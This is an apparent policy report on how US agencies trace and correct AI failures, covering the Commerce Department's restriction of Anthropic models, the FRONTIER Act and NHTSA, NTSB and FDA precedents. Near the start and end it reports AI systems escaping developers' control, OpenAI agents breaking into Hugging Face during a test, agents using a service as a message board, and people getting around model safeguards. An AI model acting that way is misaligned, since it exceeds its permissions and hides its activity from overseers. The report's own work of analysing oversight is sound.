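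Enforcement also depends heavily on who runs the agency. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, from selling a service that could generate fake reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the order, calling it an undue burden on AI innovation.

### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

The government can get a model shut down within a day, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company by letter to keep both models from foreign nationals anywhere in the world, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled them for everyone the same day, presumably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality.

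The legal basis was export control law. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. The export control statute exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the department didn't have to invite public comment, and a court would have had few grounds for reviewing the order.

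Mills calls the order the first direct use of export controls on model weights. The AI Diffusion Framework had also covered some weights, but the department dropped it before companies had to comply. Whether the order concerned an export is also debatable, because Anthropic's customers receive answers, not weights, and the department had earlier said that letting foreigners use software on a server generally doesn't export the software. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former legal adviser at the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented". They lasted 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

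The Commerce Department formally made the decision. Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Lutnick apparently had less influence. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

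Less is known about the technical evidence. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways around the safeguards, but Mills credits researchers. Chris Fall, then head of CAISI, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, and the center seems to have run its own tests a few days before the shutdown. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. The center doesn't appear to have published its results, so outsiders can't tell whether it confirmed the weakness or what repair, if any, it recommended.

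On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He also wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

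None of these promises specifies a change to the models or a test they had to pass. The parties may have agreed on technical details in private, but publicly the department stopped two products and then released them without saying whether anyone had fixed the original weakness. The department could have used the same power to require a fix, because an export licence can carry conditions. For example, a licence could have allowed access once Anthropic had installed a particular filter and CAISI had spent two weeks trying to get past it.

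The restriction also suited the problem poorly, because if anyone could get around the safeguards, an American criminal could do so as easily as a foreign one. Only Anthropic's decision to shut the models down completely dealt with both. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the restriction covered the company's own foreign employees, which may have kept some engineers from repairing the models.

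A suspension like this one could also weaken the voluntary testing programme, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how it affects companies' compliance. A developer that gives the government early access to a model may be giving it evidence for a shutdown, and so might prefer to share less.

### The September pact

In September 2026, after reports that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, President Trump asked the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies complied. CAISSI has the most suitable staff for this work, but only a few, and it has no right to inspect a company's records. Without a monitor, officials who doubted a company's compliance would have to rely mostly on the company's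 own answers.

A public promise can still have legal consequences. If a company advertises that it follows the pact but doesn't, the FTC or a state attorney general could argue that it has deceived its customers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The risk of such a claim gives companies a reason to keep precise promises, but also to make vague ones. It would be fairly easy to check whether a company kept a promise to have people review every blocked attempt to reach the internet, but very hard to enforce a commitment to "monitor agents responsibly".

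### Correction orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act comes closest among House proposals to creating a power to order corrections. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors for the bill. One of them, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July text sets out the basic design, but the update may change the details. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, it will have to start again.

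The July bill has two routes to a correction. The slower one applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed outside assessor would report on each developer at least every six months and recommend corrective actions. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do, and the assessor would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The developer would have to send the assessor's opinion to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 30 days of receiving the original report. The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to check whether the developer had made the corrections.

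This is the only mechanism discussed here with a separate step for verifying a correction. The assessor, not the official, would choose the correction, and the Under Secretary would need enough expertise to notice a poor choice. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July bill creates this office in a single line among its definitions.

The faster route is an emergency order, which the commerce secretary could use to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The restriction could apply to certain users or uses, or only while specified safeguards were missing. For example, the secretary could let hospitals go on using a model under supervision but bar its developer from offering it to the public without a particular filter, which in practice would be an order to install the filter.

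Under the July version of the bill, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before an order was issued (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. The June letter had no comparable published conditions. The bill would also make such orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk, though they might still be able to use export controls for other reasons.

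The technical requirements would only loosely constrain the secretary. The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods relevant to the finding, so a department that had published none could skip it. The secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. The secretary could therefore make another decision that gives little weight to the test results.

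The bill covers only catastrophic risks, so it would not apply to most faults, including those of the benefits agent. A separate bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A shutdown power is useful in an emergency because officials can use it without knowing the cause, though they need to know something about the cause to decide when the system can safely restart.

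### Who judges the repair

Companies can usually correct a model faster than any agency could. They have the weights, the logs and the engineers, and they can change instructions or permissions within minutes. OpenAI began correcting GPT-4o two days after it finished releasing an update. Under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary process, the developer and the assessor could spend three weeks just settling whether a proposed correction was adequate. An official who insisted on approving every correction in advance would leave faulty systems running longer and might choose a worse correction than the company's engineers would.

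The problem is that a company acting alone also decides when the repair is good enough. OpenAI acknowledged that it had released a GPT-4o update because other tests looked good, even though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. In July 2026 it resumed its agent tests two days after closing the weaknesses it had found, and the break-in at Hugging Face began four days later. Both decisions could have been made in good faith. The people who design a repair tend to test for the failure they had in mind, and each day of delay costs their company money.

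An agency can leave the first repair to the company and check it afterwards. In the benefits case, on the day the vendor discovered the errors, it could take away the agent's permission to close files without asking anyone. Before restoring the permission, it would have to give the agency the repaired version and the results of every repair it had tried. The agency would then rerun the test on files it chose itself. Assuming $1 a run, 3,000 runs would cost $3,000, plus the time of someone who knows which closures are correct.

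## How vehicle and medical device regulators trace and correct failures

Regulators of cars and medical devices already trace AI failures from the first report to the cause and get the product corrected. They have legal powers that no agency has over general-purpose models. The products they regulate are also easier to investigate and correct, and a new law could only partly reproduce these advantages for general-purpose models.

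Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so NHTSA doesn't approve a self-driving system before it goes on the road. It relies on learning about defects afterwards.

### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies to the manufacturers and operators on an attached list, from Ford to small start-ups. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in some circumstances, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a driver supervises.

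A company must report a crash within five days if the system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash and someone was killed or taken to the hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user was hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact. Companies report most less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly.

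The five days start when the company has notice of the crash. The order defines notice broadly enough to include a news story or lawsuit that the company hasn't verified. This leaves less room for delay than the state laws on frontier models. A company that breaks NHTSA's order risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

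Companies can request confidentiality from NHTSA for only three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. These are the items an outside researcher would most want when working out a cause.

The order applies only to crashes. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus while children are getting off but hits nobody, the order doesn't require a report. NHTSA has to learn about such events from complaints, the press or its own inquiries.

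NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and can move on to a more detailed engineering analysis. It can demand documents and written answers along the way. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall after giving the company a chance to respond, but companies nearly always issue recalls voluntarily before that. A software recall is usually carried out through an over-the-air update, but the company still has to file a public report describing the defect and the remedy. If the remedy doesn't seem to work, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine it.

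### The NTSB and the Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents in aviation, rail, shipping and road transport. It can subpoena evidence and determines the probable cause of an accident, but it can only recommend changes, not order them. Companies have less reason to fear its reports because it doesn't assign blame and federal law keeps the reports out of civil suits for damages.

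The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) most detailed investigation of an AI failure on the road concerns a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

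| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternately | standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | standing still |
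| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | no new classification | the operator took the wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

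Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator in emergencies. After the delay, the software still didn't brake hard, because its designers had allowed maximum braking only where that would avoid a collision altogether. The car had about 73 feet left when the software detected the emergency, and the police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that full braking after a delay of a fifth of a second would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph.

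Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. With Volvo's braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber's simulation of its revised software also avoided the crash. Both companies were testing their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the exact results deserve some caution. An investigator would want similar replays for an AI agent, with one condition changed.

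Even so, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause, and found that her phone had distracted her. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her around that time. Records that the police obtained from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes.

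The investigators then asked why Uber had relied on one inattentive person, and most of what they found could not have been learned from the code alone. The company had cut the operators in each car from two to one the previous autumn. It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. It rarely checked the video of its operators, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's video. The agency named Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

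Uber changed the software, put a second person back in each car and kept Volvo's braking switched on. The NTSB's report took 20 months. The NTSB also recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety plans before testing on public roads, and that NHTSA review those plans, according to ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety. NHTSA was free to decline, and for years afterwards it kept submission voluntary.

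### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office in San Francisco, the employees tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging didn't play. Cruise also omitted the dragging from the written report it filed that afternoon and from a second report eight days later. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the civil case in September 2024, notes that Cruise first described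 the dragging in a report on 3 November.

Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, and anyone who watched it to the end could have seen what happened. But an agency that receives many reports tends to start with the written summaries, so a misleading summary can delay an investigation even when the agency has the recording.

The reporting order made the omission punishable. Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000 for providing a false record. For at least two years, it also had to report every 90 days on its software updates, its known traffic violations and the measurements it used to judge safety. A review of its older reports found four more that needed more detail. A frontier developer that omits an embarrassing fact from a voluntary report does not violate any comparable order, although an outright lie to a federal agency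 can still be a crime.

California acted faster than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence for driverless cars, and a month after the crash Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update (Fortune, 2024).

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the press and began an investigation on 17 October that is still open. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before.

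Waymo traced the failure to two parts of its software that each had a sensible purpose but caused a fault when combined. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting behind a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on. Waymo could compare software releases with the events that followed them, which is hard to do for an AI model that its developer may change without telling the customer.

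Waymo began sending out a repair on 5 November and finished on 17 November. Meanwhile, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Five of the incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that an update would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In a published email, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall. A regulator needs to write little more than these three short questions if the company has a duty to answer. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

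More incidents followed. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) draws on video evidence and notes that the bus had external cameras. The NTSB published these facts in March as preliminary, without stating a probable cause. They suggest that human error outside the recalled software can produce the same dangerous result, so Waymo may have fixed the fault it described without solving the problem.

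On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the repair (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

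The fact that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the repair is little evidence of whether the repair helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and roughly 37 school weeks passed between then and the query. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the repair. A share of 60% would mean that the rate fell by nearly two-thirds, while a share of 90% would mean that it more than doubled. Growth in the distance driven would make the repair look somewhat better in either case. The total count is not public, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed, but NHTSA can because it can demand the mileage and the dates.

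In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo restricted its cars before it had a final fix. The cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so by 20 April the company had limited where and when they operated in bad weather and updated its maps. When NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall, the final remedy was still in development. After trouble in construction zones, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it could identify and address the causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report (Waymo (2026)). Restrictions like these protect people before anyone knows the cause, as removing the benefits agent's permission to close cases would.

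### How the FDA handles AI that changes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before anyone can sell them. It has authorised more than 1,200, mainly for reading medical images. For most, the manufacturer shows that the product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

AI devices made this review awkward, because a manufacturer may want to retrain its model every few months and a significant change normally needs a new submission. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should include a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.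 Changes outside the plan may still need one.

A company that sells software for finding collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a test set that the developers never train on. If the test set had 300 collapsed lungs, a score of 92% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the FDA might ask for more cases. Deciding which changes need a new review is much easier for this software than it would be for frontier models under the FRONTIER Act, because the software has one stated use and doctors can usually determine whether a lung has collapsed.

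Finding faults after a device goes on sale is harder. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties. The FDA has long published these reports in a database called MAUDE, which it designed for physical devices such as pumps and implants.

In 2024 Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI and that another 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 60%, a range too wide to give officials much help in deciding what to investigate.

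In 2023, David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 safety events involving medical devices. Of these, 82% involved problems with the data that reached the device, such as poor images. Mistakes in how people used the devices were rarer but about four times as likely to harm someone. This fits the pattern in the benefits case, where a missing document can do more damage than errors in the model's reasoning.

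Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports for 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023, and a handful of devices accounted for nearly all of them. The other devices may be very safe, but it seems at least as likely that nobody notices when they fail. It is much clearer that something went wrong when a car hits someone than when software misses a small tumour. The doctor may miss the tumour too, and by the time another scan reveals it a year later, the hospital may have replaced that version of the software.

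Recalls are a second source of information about device failures. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues found that 60 of the 950 AI devices they studied had been recalled, 182 times in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that the initial review misses some faults that appear soon after a device enters use. The FDA can order a recall when a device would probably cause serious harm or death, but manufacturers usually start one themselves before it does.

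### The people who do the work

All three agencies are short of specialists, and two of them have lost many employees since the start of 2025. NHTSA's workforce was due to fall 28% that year, from 772 to 555, mostly through offers to leave with pay. Earlier in the year, it had reportedly dismissed three of the roughly seven people in its automated vehicle safety office. NHTSA named the same investigator in the documents that opened the school bus investigation and a January 2026 investigation of a Waymo car that struck a child. This may only reflect sensible specialisation, but it also suggests that NHTSA has few people to put on such cases.

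The NTSB has about 400 employees to cover all kinds of transport. It seems to have avoided staff losses on that scale, although the president removed its vice chair in May 2025. The agency can manage with so few people because it chooses which road crashes to investigate and gives the companies involved party status in the inquiry, so that their engineers supply data and explanations. NTSB staff then compare those with other evidence, as they did in Tempe.

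The FDA is far larger. In March 2025, the government announced that it would cut about 3,500 of the agency's employees, nearly a fifth. It said the cuts would spare device reviewers, but they depend on laboratory, policy and administrative staff. The FDA had already dismissed some device reviewers in February, including people who worked on AI, and called many of them back within days. None of the three agencies regularly publishes a count of its AI specialists.

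### What carries over to general-purpose models

The agencies could trace these failures with modest staffs because much of the evidence already existed and companies had to hand it over.

| Condition | Self-driving cars | AI medical devices | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | detailed sensor and software logs | uneven, and reports often lack detail | logs exist, but no federal law says what developers must keep |
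| Task | drive safely and obey traffic law | usually one kind of reading or measurement | almost anything a customer asks |
| Outside evidence | injuries, damage, other people's cameras | later scans and diagnoses | sometimes a victim's own logs |
| Federal duty to report | crashes, within five days for serious ones | deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | none |
| Federal power to order a recall | yes | yes, for serious dangers | none |

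Congress could supply some of what is missing by requiring developers to keep agents' records, report failures as soon as they learn of them and answer an agency's questions, with penalties for omissions. It could also give an agency the power to order recalls, but a recall would not reach copies of open weights, which the developer does not control. Waymo was able to update every affected car within two weeks because it owned them all.

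NHTSA can know that a Waymo car should wait for a school bus without understanding how its software works. Regulators would have more trouble establishing what a general-purpose model should do, because a law can't give it a single task. A frontier model might write a poem in one conversation and repair a hospital's network in the next, and experts would often disagree about what it should have done. A bad answer also doesn't leave wreckage as a car crash does, so the person who relied on it may never learn that it was wrong.

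These difficulties are smaller when a company uses the model for one narrow task, as with the benefits agent, which also has a legal standard for closing each case and case files separate from the vendor's logs. An agency could oversee it much as NHTSA oversees Waymo, if the agency had the same right to demand records. But many benefits offices might use the same underlying model, and tracing a fault they share would still require evidence from its developer.

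## What institutions have been proposed, and what they would need

Members of Congress, think tanks and AI companies have proposed several bodies that could test general-purpose models or investigate their failures. The most modest plan would give CAISI another $10 million a year, and the most ambitious would let the government stop a training run. Congress has enacted none of them. Dozens of AI bills were pending in Congress in September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Any that don't pass by early January will lapse, and the next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both houses.

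AI safety has supporters in both parties. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill in September (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus in November (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

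### A larger CAISSI

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 18 June, would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. It would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The science committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none a week after its introduction. The bill doesn't seem to have reached the House floor.

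According to the legislation tracker Modern Action, the bill would keep the center at NIST, testing would stay voluntary for companies, and the center could not regulate them. The main gain would be stability, because a commerce secretary could no longer close the center without Congress. At the cost per employee worked out earlier from IFP's figures, $20 million would pay for about 44 people. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a plan from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, puts the present staff at 20 to 30. But an authorisation only permits spending. The appropriations committees decide each year how much the center gets, and they could leave it at $10 million.

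Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. At a July hearing, he said the center would need closer to $100 million a year, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that it could use more, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Obernolte had offered an amendment for $100 million in committee but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer's sources instead attribute the withdrawal to a House rule that caps such bills at an amount set by the appropriators, in this case $20 million. The House Science Committee also lists a withdrawn amendment that would have let the center hire enough technical experts for its work.

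Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed the $100 million in June in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have authorised that sum for each of three years and let the center charge fees to large developers and their auditors, which it could spend without waiting for Congress to appropriate them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. Cybersecurity Dive reported that some Republicans objected to the regulation itself. The sponsors never introduced the whole draft, but they put parts of it into separate bills, including the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

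IFP reached a similar figure, $84 million a year, by pricing the tasks the administration had already given the center. It also priced a limited version at $26 million. The staff numbers below are each cost divided by $350,000, IFP's estimate of the cost of a technical employee.

| Work | Yearly cost | Technical staff | What the $26 million version would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 | joint research with the military research agency DARPA |
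| Building tests and standards | $24.6 million | 70 | all but basic tests and standards |
| Tracking AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million | 39 | frequent testing with a full set of tests |
| Sharing results and working with industry and allies | $10.2 million | 29 | adding AI incidents to industry standards |

These items come to $52 million. With one support employee for every six technical ones, plus overhead, contracts and computing at IFP's rates, the total is about $79 million. The remaining $5 million probably covers leadership and other costs outside those ratios. Nearly half of the $52 million would go to building tests and standards. IFP expects the tests to last many years before they need major updates, which looks optimistic given how quickly public benchmarks have become too easy. IFP plans to move the staff who build the tests to other work afterward, which the center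 could not do if the tests needed major updates sooner.

### Moving the center out of NIST

The Great American AI Act draft would have moved the center out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. The science committee's bill only asks for a study of such a move. NIST writes standards by consensus with industry, and companies share information with it partly because it can't punish them. If NIST housed a body that licenses auditors and refers developers for prosecution, companies might be less willing to cooperate with its other laboratories.

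Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the center from the Commerce Department to Energy, Defense or State, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth and might put that ahead of safety. Energy looks like the best of these on technical grounds, since it has supercomputers and its laboratories have expertise in nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. But another department's secretary could redirect the center as easily as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did, so the director's legal position probably matters more than the department.

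The draft would give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This access would have helped in June, when the center's tests of Anthropic's models seem to have had little influence. But the commerce secretary would still appoint the director, and the draft sets no fixed term.

### Private verifiers and federal research centers

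Under the same draft, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the center. Twice a year, the verifier would check whether the developer had followed its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The verifier would get unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to disclose in its report any limits on what it saw.

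A verifier paid by developers has a reason to be lenient. Illinois has passed a law that requires audits but gives no state agency explicit power to write the detailed rules. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal analysis of the draft, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The federal center could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the license of a verifier that broke them. Anthropic's June framework would also rate evaluators and assign them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assignment addresses the problem more directly because a verifier that doesn't choose its customers can't win them by being lenient.

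The draft is weaker on what happens after a bad report. The government could penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier or denying it access, but Bullock finds it unclear whether the developer would have to act on the verifier's advice. Another clause bars any government from regulating an activity using information about it that a company gave the center. Its drafters probably meant to encourage voluntary sharing, but a developer's lawyers might try to apply it to audit records too. The center's statute would also expire after three years, and audits would start only after the first, so Congress would have about four rounds of reports from which to judge the system.

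Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would use federally funded research centers to check the NSA's classified tests. It names MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the MITRE National Security Engineering Center, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four already work with the relevant agencies, so they could start sooner than a new industry of licensed verifiers. Their employees are also outside the federal pay scale. Liu concedes that another assessor adds time and cost, but thinks the existing contracts make both manageable.

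### A review board and a commission

After the November outages, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The proposals also include safeguards for agencies' own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. When the report appeared on 18 November, Congress had very little time left to pass a bill that session.

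The Biden administration set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and industry. In a 2024 report on how Chinese hackers had got into officials' Microsoft email accounts, the board called the company's security culture inadequate. The board had no subpoena power, and its members had other full-time jobs. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A similar board for AI incidents would need members whom a department can't dismiss in the middle of an inquiry, the power to demand records, and full-time investigators. It could then do much of what the NTSB does for crashes.

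Zoë Baird's proposed commission would come before any of these bodies and help Congress choose among them. It would answer four questions: what the federal government should do and what capabilities it needs, how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers, how to share information, and which international agreements are most urgent. Baird wants Congress ready to legislate by spring, but a commission appointed in January would not report until July. The 9/11 Commission, one of her precedents, took 20 months with about 80 staff and cost $15 million. She would therefore require embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews right away.

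### A regulator that can say no

Representative Ro Khanna has suggested an independent AI agency modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC licenses reactors, can order a plant to shut down, and keeps at least two of its own inspectors at most operating plants. It reassigns these inspectors after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to plant staff. In recent years, the NRC has had about 2,800 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, nearly all of it from industry fees.

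The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five commissioners, and no more than three can belong to one party. This structure once gave it considerable protection from the White House. But President Trump removed a commissioner in June 2025, and that year the Supreme Court let him remove members of other independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals. Members of a new AI commission could not count on keeping their seats.

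In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a regulator modelled on the FAA. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails safety tests. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, would not let the evaluator block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

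In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the idea to training. The outline, which is not yet a bill, has five elements:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A company would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
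- The government could block training that it judged too risky.

The case for examining AI systems during training is fairly strong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check just before public release would have come too late. Evaluators inside the company could have read the June alarm about agents using a service as a message board and asked why the test was still running. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause.

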